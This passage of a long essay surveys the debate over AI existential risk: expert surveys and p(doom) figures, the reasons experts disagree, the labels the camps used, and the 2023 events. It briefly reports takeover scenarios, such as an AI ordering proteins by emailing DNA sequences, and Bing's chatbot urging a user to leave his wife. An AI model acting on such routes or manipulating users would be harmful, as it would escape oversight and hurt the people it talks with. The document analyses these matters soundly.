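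## Expert opinion and stated probabilities as evidence

People who had no tested model of AI risk could still ask what the experts thought. In 2010, expert opinion seemed to favour the sceptics. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a defence of her survey methods, recalls that people often assumed or said that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. By January 2024, headlines were reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the surveys in between show little rise in researchers' estimates, so the old assumption had probably been wrong for some time.

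In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

### Kruel's emails and the first survey

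In 2010 Alexander Kruel asked LessWrong why other thinkers seemed less alarmed than Yudkowsky, and in 2011 he began writing to researchers. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces his email and lists 36 people who answered, including the AI researchers Nils Nilsson and Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel asked when AI would match people at science and engineering, and how likely it would then be to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years. Finally, he asked for the probability of human extinction within 100 years if someone built a self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe.

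That wording assumes that someone builds the AI. A researcher who saw a 20% chance of the AI being built, and a 10% chance of extinction if it was, would answer 10%, although their estimate of the overall risk would be 2%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a range of about 5% to 50%. Other answers were more reassuring. In *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, the Icelandic institute IIIM thought that two of the interviews had helped dispel people's concerns.

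Some LessWrong members feared that the questions would make the subject look silly, and a version of LessWrong's page on the series called it "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel replied in *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he had twice asked the forum to improve the questions and revised them each time. The interviews show that some experts took the risk seriously, but they don't show how many did, because Kruel chose whom to ask and the list leaves out anyone who didn't reply.

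In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried to measure the spread of opinion. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Asked | Replied | Average for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
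| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and the invitation said the results would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence. With the four groups weighted equally, the overall figure would have been 14%. The 8% from the most-cited authors is better evidence of mainstream opinion, though it comes from only 29 people.

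### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed a much larger population in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and again asked about five possible outcomes. This time the questions were about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results.

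| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where respondents had published | Two conferences | Two conferences | Five conferences and a journal |
| Response rate | About a fifth | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers became less hopeful and more supportive of safety research, but their median estimate of disaster stayed at 5%, even after the release of ChatGPT. The average was 9% in 2023, close to the 8% that the most-cited authors had given ten years earlier, although the two surveys defined the machines differently. The 5% figure was controversial from the start, partly because the people who ran the 2016 survey were worried about extinction. That survey produced one of the most discussed papers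 of 2017, although Grace points out that the paper's abstract covered only when AI would reach various milestones.

Other surveys produced different numbers. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

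### 5% or 16%

Nearly all of the 2023 survey's 2,778 respondents answered the question about five outcomes. Each person then received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
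| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, while the mean is their sum divided by their number. If nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, almost the same as in the second row. If the most worried researcher switches from 70% to 100%, the mean rises to more than 19% but the median does not change. The mean is usually higher than the median because nobody can answer below zero to balance the high answers.

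A journalist could accurately report from the same 1,321 answers that the typical researcher saw a 5% risk, that researchers on average saw a 16% risk, or that almost half saw a risk of at least 10%. The 5% figure is the median, or middle answer. The 16% figure is the mean, which is more useful to someone who has to act on the answers and considers each respondent equally likely to be right. A more optimistic headline could have reported that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

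The answers are not very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third question should have received lower answers than the second, but it received higher ones. Extinction is also only one kind of extremely bad outcome, yet the mean was lowest for the question about extremely bad outcomes in general. Perhaps people give disaster a lower probability when they have to divide 100% between it and four other outcomes. Small changes in wording mattered even more for dates. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every job only by 2116.

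### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made respondents assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He said the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen.

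Grace answered that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. When critics pointed out that some of her funders supported effective altruism, a movement that gives much attention to extinction, she cited her own essay on the weaknesses of the case for AI risk.

Dietterich was right about the first question in the table, but the other three do not contain that assumption, and their medians are at least as high. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because one respondent may have imagined a rogue superintelligence and another a permanent dictatorship, and both could have written 5%. Grace admits that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of extinction is therefore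 misleading.

The low response rate was another worry. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper, noted that AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. Grace added that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result did not depend on people who were already worried.

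The results could still be biased because people like Dietterich stayed away, disliking the questions. But 58% of those who answered the first question, or roughly 1,600 researchers, saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Even if everyone who ignored the survey thought the risk was zero, these answers would refute the claim that nobody in AI was worried, though the 1,600 would then be only about 8% of the 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted.

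*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) later re-examined how to combine the forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones. It did not re-examine the answers about extinction, so it did not address this problem.

The researchers' answers are a good reason to investigate the risk but a poor measure of it, because even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believed. They know how AI systems work, but Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers have no special training in forecasting. In 2023 they expected AI to need more than ten years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but it had solved several by 2026. This suggests they underestimated AI's progress, though it does not show whether they underestimated the danger.

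### p(doom)

People online called such estimates "P(doom)". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term, in a LessWrong comment of May 2009. For years it was a shorthand, and partly a joke, among forum members and AI researchers. After the release of GPT-4 it became a standard interview question, and in December 2023 the New York Times called it a "grim new A.I. metric". Bengio put his at about 20% in July 2023, while Yudkowsky's is above 95% and LeCun's is below 0.01%.

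A stated probability can be more precise than words. Two people who both think AI "might" end humanity could mean 1% and 50%, and they may want very different policies. Numbers also let other people check the reasoning. Bengio's estimate drew on a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years and a chance of more than 50% that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity. Multiplying those figures gives more than 25%, which is higher than his estimate, so he must also have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that humanity would survive.

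A single probability can leave out much of what a person believes. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of AI taking over at about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he would say 10 to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. In a 2024 LessWrong post called "Stop talking about p(doom)", Isaac King was among those who complained that people rarely say what counts as doom, what period their estimate covers, or whether it assumes that advanced AI gets built.

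A deeper objection is that p(doom) makes a guess look like a measurement. When a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about one in five such days. Nobody can check a probability of extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to do the checking. The figures may also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Grace describes a study in which college graduates first saw examples of rare events, like the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of other graduates. A change that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, as far as she knows, and that AI researchers who have thought more about the subject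 give similar or slightly higher figures.

Numbers are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of them would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute's report presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after critics objected. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests asking people about a series of better-defined events that could lead to catastrophe, instead of about the catastrophe itself. Carlsmith had done something close to this, and the approach at least shows where two people's estimates diverge.

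### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether differences in what experts knew could explain their disagreement. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he had emailed. Among respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a weaker statement than it sounds, because 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

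Field found two clusters of beliefs, which resemble the sides in Karnofsky's dispute over tool AI. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Only 21% of the whole sample knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field writes in the abstract, less accurately, that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

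Field suggested that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety than those who find the idea silly. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, and most of those had come through a fellowship in the field. Not knowing the term also did not always mean rejecting the idea, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

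Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions barely changed. Reading one short text is a weak test of what years of reading might do, but the result does not support the idea that ignorance causes scepticism.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the experts' reasoning in *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026 into chains of premises. They then compared optimists and pessimists on existential risk in more than 9,000 pairings, including people who had never debated each other, and looked for the premises on which each pair first disagreed.

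About 40% of these basic disagreements concerned causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned present facts and 11% values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk above 99%, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and argues that a failure would leave no second chance.

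These percentages describe the guests of one podcast, and people often leave their values unstated in conversation. The models inferred what speakers left out, but they could have missed some conflicts over values or identified others that did not exist. The result still fits the exchanges between Grace and her critics in 2022 and between LeCun and Russell in 2019, which were also about how AI would develop and whether people could correct its faults. Some of the forecasts can be checked as time passes. It is much harder to find out whether humanity could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, because no one can test it safely.

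## The names each side gave the other

Experts mostly disagreed about the causes and likelihood of existential risk, while people on forums and social media often used labels to argue about each other. To judge a label, it helps to ask what claim it expresses, whether that claim is relevant to how dangerous AI is, and whether the people it describes accepted the label.

### What the concerned called their subject

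Yudkowsky first called the subject "Friendly AI", as in his 2001 paper *Creating Friendly AI*. The name meant, roughly, AI that acts benevolently towards people. A MIRI employee later explained that the name made the problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values, while MIRI also meant the technical work of making a powerful machine safe to direct. LessWrong readers still wrote "UFAI" for unfriendly AI in 2015, but the glossary *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* lists "Friendly AI" as a term that people no longer use.

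"AI safety" replaced it from about 2015. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, this was an effort to make work on extinction respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, discussed a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. The effort partly succeeded, but researchers with no particular interest in extinction could now also say they worked on AI safety. The institute's other research director called himself a safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher.

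People worried about extinction therefore wanted a narrower word. Paul Christiano had called his work "AI control", but in 2017 he switched to "AI alignment" at MIRI's suggestion and renamed his blog to match. The future institute director wrote in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become the more popular term. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, from October 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that people could already build AI that was "safe" in the sense that it wouldn't destroy the world, and that the hard part was building AI that was both safe and powerful enough to matter. He preferred "alignment", but already expected to need another word. In the LessWrong thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, however, a teacher at Smith College preferred "AI safety" because newcomers understood it.

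Large language models soon changed the meaning of "alignment" too. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received and did not reliably follow instructions. It would translate "apple" into French if the user knew to type two other fruits with their translations first. Developers used alignment techniques to turn such models into products anyone could use. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by the same former director, recounts how the word came to mean little more than getting language models to do what people want. A company can truthfully call a chatbot aligned in this sense without knowing whether a far more capable successor would be safe.

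"X-risk", short for existential risk, was harder to stretch to other topics because it names the disaster and not the research. Grace used it in the title of her 2022 critique. Late that year people on LessWrong and Twitter began to use "AI notkilleveryoneism", a joking name chosen because nobody could mistake it for work on self-driving cars. Yudkowsky complained that "AI safety" now covered "short-term publishable, fundable" topics. On 21 March 2023 MIRI (2023) published a post about an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem, with the older name in brackets. A blog post of 10 May, *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), welcomed how much more openly people could discuss the subject since the pause letter.

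One forum member pointed out that the new name was also flawed, because it implies that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone, which some people who fear an AI takeover do not believe. The name never spread far beyond the people who had invented it.

None of these names is neutral. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024, first released in December 2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas object that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. They also think "misalignment" is too mild a word for a system that unfairly deprives someone of a job. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found no consensus among researchers on which topics the term covers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

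### Religion, machine-breaking and films

"Singularitarian" began as a name that believers used for themselves. Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, when he was still eager to bring about superintelligence. Critics preferred "the rapture of the nerds", which the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as a book title in 2012. In some Christian teaching, God takes believers up to heaven in the Rapture. Critics who used the phrase implied that people expect superintelligence because they want salvation from a machine instead of God. In 2014 the journalist David Auerbach wrote in Slate that Yudkowsky and much of his forum expected the singularity to produce a machine version of God.

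The comparison to religion fits people who expected to live forever better than those who expected to die. In Yudkowsky's later view, a superintelligence built with existing methods would kill believers and unbelievers alike. The resemblance is a fair reason to check for wishful thinking, but it can't prove that people are wrong. People worried about AI did not adopt the phrase, and Yudkowsky's institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013.

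Calling people Luddites is nearly the opposite charge, that they fear machines. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, gave an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. In December 2015, its ten nominees included "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse"; the state of Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science; and opponents of genetically improved food (ITIF, 2015). In January, ITIF (2016) announced that the first of these had won a month-long public vote with 27%.

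ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking but then said, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He added that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. His real complaint was that frightening talk could reduce support for research. That would be harmful if AI were safe but possibly helpful if it were not, so the complaint depends on whether AI is safe, a question the award avoided. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* replied that not all innovation is good. It also recalled that the main winners for 2014, the year before Musk and his allies won, were the American states that had stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers.

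The third picture came from the Terminator films, in which an AI called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. LeCun and Zador put the Terminator in the title of their 2019 article, and Atkinson referred to "sci-fi doomsday scenarios". The comparison implies that worried people got their fear from films and expect machines to hate them. Neither Bostrom's argument nor Carlsmith's requires hatred, so rejecting the films' story does little to refute them. Resemblance to fiction is also poor evidence that something won't happen, since novelists described journeys to the Moon long before anyone made one.

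Supporters generally rejected the picture, though some of their own scenarios encouraged it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a scenario from the website AI 2027 in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and then uses drones to kill the survivors.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" was in use by 2008 on forums about peak oil, where people expected society to collapse once oil production declined. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a cartoon man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". The following year the word became a common name for people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe. By 2023 people were applying it to anyone worried about AI.

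In its older uses, "doomer" describes someone who has given up. Most people worried about AI, including the most pessimistic, have not. Yudkowsky thought humanity would probably fail to prevent the disaster, but he still proposed ways to prevent it and asked governments to act. Many so-called doomers were also enthusiastic about technology in general, except for AI.

It is unclear how worried someone has to be to count as a doomer. A LessWrong member asked a few people at a party and got different answers. For some, it meant a person who put the chance of catastrophe at 80% or more, while for others 5% was enough if the person thought the problem deserved serious attention. A third group meant the researchers around MIRI. By the broadest definition, Carlsmith and Yudkowsky were both doomers, despite the wide gap between their estimates. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later proposed separate names:

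| Stated chance of catastrophe | Bensinger's name |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | AGI risk fractionalist |
| About 2 to 20% | AGI-wary |
| About 20 to 80% | AGI-alarmed |
| Above 80% | AGI-grim |

These names are more precise, but they didn't catch on.

The LessWrong member's main objection was that "doomer" turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can change their mind in response to new evidence, but if being a doomer is part of their identity, doing so may mean leaving a group of friends. Opponents also find it easier to dismiss a kind of person than an argument. One commenter replied that outsiders needed a short name for a movement that was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on politics. If people in the movement kept abandoning the names they had used for themselves, the commenter wrote, critics had to choose between being inaccurate and being rude.

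People worried about AI risk accepted "doomer" more than any other label, though often reluctantly. One LessWrong member reported that people in and around AI safety offices in Berkeley commonly used it, often without meaning an insult. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes his change from AI optimist to doomer. The word is somewhat less insulting now that people apply it to themselves, but it is still just as vague.

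"Decel", short for "decelerationist", came from the accelerationists of 2022 and 2023 and sounds like "incel", a name for men bitter about their lack of sex. Calling someone a decel meant saying they wanted to slow AI down, which was true of people who signed the pause letter but not of those who only wanted more safety research. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk did not commit him to a view on how fast AI should be developed. The word describes a policy, so it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Most people who wanted a slowdown spoke of a "pause" instead.

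### TESCREAL

In 2023 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a label that made a much larger claim. TESCREAL stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits
- extropianism, an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to intelligence spreading through space
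- rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres argued that these movements overlap, share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. They grouped accelerationists, who promise a utopia built by AI, with doomers, who warn of an apocalypse, because both treat superintelligence as the most important event in history.

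This account is partly accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both called themselves transhumanists, and the same people did move between several of these groups. But overlapping membership does not mean that everyone shares every belief. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, though "apparently I'm great friends with them". Many effective altruists mainly wanted to help the world's poor and were astonished to be linked with eugenics. Bristow and colleagues note that even critics who use the acronym admit that nobody knows how far AI developers hold these ideologies.

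The history of these ideas cannot show whether AI could end humanity. Ronald Fisher, who did much to establish the use of p-values, was a committed eugenicist, but scientists judge his methods by whether they work. That history is more relevant to how people set priorities. Someone who gives great weight to people living millions of years from now will rank extinction above almost everything else, and a critic can reasonably dispute that ranking without disputing that AI could cause extinction.

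Few of the people TESCREAL was meant to describe adopted the label. Critics found it a convenient way to reject the whole group at once.

### The basilisk and SneerClub

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future AI, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years, partly because Roko had said the idea was giving someone nightmares. The ban made "Roko's basilisk" famous, and critics used it as evidence that LessWrong was a cult. Yudkowsky had rejected the argument, because once such an AI existed it would gain nothing by punishing people. The episode is evidence about how the forum was run, but Bostrom and Carlsmith did not use the basilisk as a premise.

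SneerClub was a Reddit forum for mocking LessWrong and related communities. After the extinction statement of May 2023, a member who enjoyed the mockery but still took the risk seriously asked about the signatories in a thread titled *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?* One person answered that "AI safety is to tech companies what greenwashing is to oil companies". Another asked whether it was a coincidence that the warnings had gone mainstream as venture capital was drying up. When the first member replied that some signatories were respected researchers who had nothing to do with AI safety, someone thanked them for recognising names "who genuinely believe that Skynet is going to kill humanity".

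The thread also contained real arguments. One member doubted that an AI could make itself superintelligent just by thinking, because it would still need experiments and be limited by its hardware. Hanson made a similar case against Yudkowsky in 2008. Another member thought most LessWrong members were sincere but wrong. A moderator then locked the thread, calling it a "worked example of why sneerclub is not debate club". A person who defended the warnings reported being banned. Forums on both sides had ways of hiding opinions that members disliked, but SneerClub openly refused to debate.

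### When origins and interests matter

The best defence of asking who is speaking, and why, is that most readers can't check the arguments themselves and have to rely on testimony. The short case of 2023 relied on testimony too, since one of its premises was that many leading scientists were worried. Readers are entitled to ask whether those scientists are independent and what they gain.

Suppose an expert is twice as likely to sign a warning if the danger is serious as if it isn't. If ten experts decide independently and all sign, their signatures multiply the odds that the danger is serious by 1,024. If nine of them just follow the first, the ten signatures only double the odds. This matters because many of the early warnings came from one small community. Motives matter too, because talk of extinction can help AI companies by making their products seem powerful and attracting recruits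 and investors, as Bristow and colleagues point out.

This reasoning gives readers less cause to trust the people issuing the warning, but it doesn't weaken their argument. Carlsmith's claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones is equally strong whatever his motives, and a reader who can follow it doesn't need to trust him. Motives are also hard to establish. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" meant to hype AI companies' products, but Wennerberg presumes that safety researchers are sincere. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* takes the middle position that doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith while others exploited them. If so, exposing the people who exploit the warning doesn't show whether it is true.

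### More than two camps

Many of the labels also assumed there were only two sides. Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes behind one such division. "Ethics" people supposedly care about present harms, see the causes as social and dismiss claims about AI's abilities as hype, while "Alignment" people supposedly care about extinction, see the problem as technical and believe those claims.

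The paper found that the two groups tended to differ in their values, academic backgrounds and opinions of how much developers can do about the outcome. A root disagreement was over how likely AI is to escape human control. But both groups thought technology companies usually failed to take responsibility seriously, and both supported many of the same regulations. The paper also lists nine questions on which people disagree, such as whether intelligence can be measured, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. If each question had only two answers, there would be 512 possible combinations, and two camps would describe only two of them. Real opinions are not spread evenly over these combinations, because some answers tend to go together. The paper is a review, not a survey, so it doesn't measure how many people fit neither stereotype.

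The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described three factions in an essay for the New York Times, which Schneier reposted in October 2023 as *AI risks*. "Doomsayers" such as Hinton and Bengio talked about safety, "reformers" such as Joy Buolamwini talked about ethics or integrity, and "warriors" talked about national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders thought these word choices helped reveal people's motives.

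Adding a third faction makes the essay's account of the debate more accurate, but some people still don't fit its categories. It lists Sam Altman with the warriors, though he had signed the extinction statement, as had Hinton and Bengio. It also describes the doomsayers as worried about the far future. A reader called Medo replied that the problem was urgent because many people now expected human-level AI within ten years. Medo also asked what Musk's opinions on who should have children had to do with AI risk, and thought the essay was meant "to discredit the concern by association".

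In 2026, headlines such as Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* still divided people into two groups. This leaves out people like the experts in Field's survey who called catastrophic risks overstated but still thought researchers should be concerned about them.

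## How ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed who argued and what about

Until late 2022, most people who argued about AI and extinction were discussing machines that nobody could use. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, anyone with an internet connection could test a capable system and form an opinion of it. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalls in Techdirt's *2023*, a critical history of that year, that the first arguments in the press were about copyright and students cheating. Six months after the release, newspapers were reporting warnings of human extinction from some of the best-known people in AI.

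### The Bing transcript

In February 2023 Microsoft and Google introduced rival chatbots, Bing and Bard. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with Bing for about two hours and published the transcript. Using the name Sydney, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When he asked about its darker side, its replies described hacking computers and spreading misinformation.

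Roose worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and he cited the conversation itself as evidence. He did not predict extinction. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, treated the episode as an ordinary software fault. He said companies normally fix a bug and apologise to the customer, but this one had become "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history".

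The transcript showed that a large company had released a system without knowing how it would behave in a long conversation. It was weak evidence that the system wanted anything, because Roose had asked for a dark persona and the model had learned from human writing, which contains many dark characters.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. By the start of April, more than a thousand people had signed it, including Musk, Bengio and Russell. They asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They expressed their fears as questions, such as whether people should automate away all the jobs or develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us".

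The signatories cited as evidence existing research and OpenAI's remark that it might become important to get independent review before training future systems. They offered no new argument that extinction was likely. According to Techdirt, many of them did not believe AI posed an existential risk and signed to draw attention to other dangers. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people feared extinction.

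Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected that the letter neglected present harms. Ng and LeCun argued in an online discussion in April that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the signatories were asking for far too little.

### Yudkowsky in TIME

On 29 March, Yudkowsky argued in a TIME essay, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough", that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt.

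His evidence consisted of arguments and comparisons. He compared humanity to a ten-year-old playing chess against the best program, who will lose even though nobody can say in advance which moves will beat the child. He wrote that an AI confined to the internet could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and so gain a way to act in the physical world. He also complained that OpenAI planned to leave much of the work on alignment to future AI systems. Similar arguments had circulated on LessWrong for years, but they were new to most of TIME's readers.

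Critics accused him of encouraging violence. He answered that he meant governments enforcing an international agreement, not individuals acting alone. His proposal makes sense only to someone nearly as certain as he was. A strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, and that risk is hard to justify for someone who accepts Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%.

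### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton announced on 1 May that he had left Google, and began to warn the public about AI. Critics could not easily dismiss him as an outsider, because he was a pioneer of the field. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but said he no longer thought so.

His main technical argument was that thousands of copies of one neural network can study different material and then pool the resulting changes, so that every copy benefits from what the others have learned. If 10,000 copies each read a different book in a day, every copy could draw on all 10,000 books by the evening, while a person reading one book a day would need about 27 years to read them.

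This is a good reason to expect AI to overtake people in knowledge, but it doesn't show what goals such a system would have. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, criticised Hinton's conduct rather than his argument. She said he had not supported Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they clashed with Google over their own warnings.

### The extinction statement

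On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the California congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia among the signatories.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk was short because its signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the center had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

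The statement's only evidence was its list of names. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) reproduces the BBC's summary of four dangers that the center had described elsewhere. People might use AI to design chemical weapons, misinformation might destabilise society, a few people might use AI for surveillance and censorship, and humanity might become helplessly dependent on machines. None of these dangers requires an AI that seeks power. Readers of the BBC's summary and readers of Yudkowsky's essay would have come away with very different ideas of what the experts feared.

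Martin Rees, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepted the comparison with pandemics but argued in The Independent that AI would not mean the death of humanity. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July, granted that AI could help cause millions of deaths, for example by behaving unexpectedly in an automated nuclear weapons system, but argued that such a disaster was more likely to involve flawed AI than superintelligent AI. Hanna and Bender were harsher in Scientific American, where they accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

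### Weiss-Blatt's account of a panic

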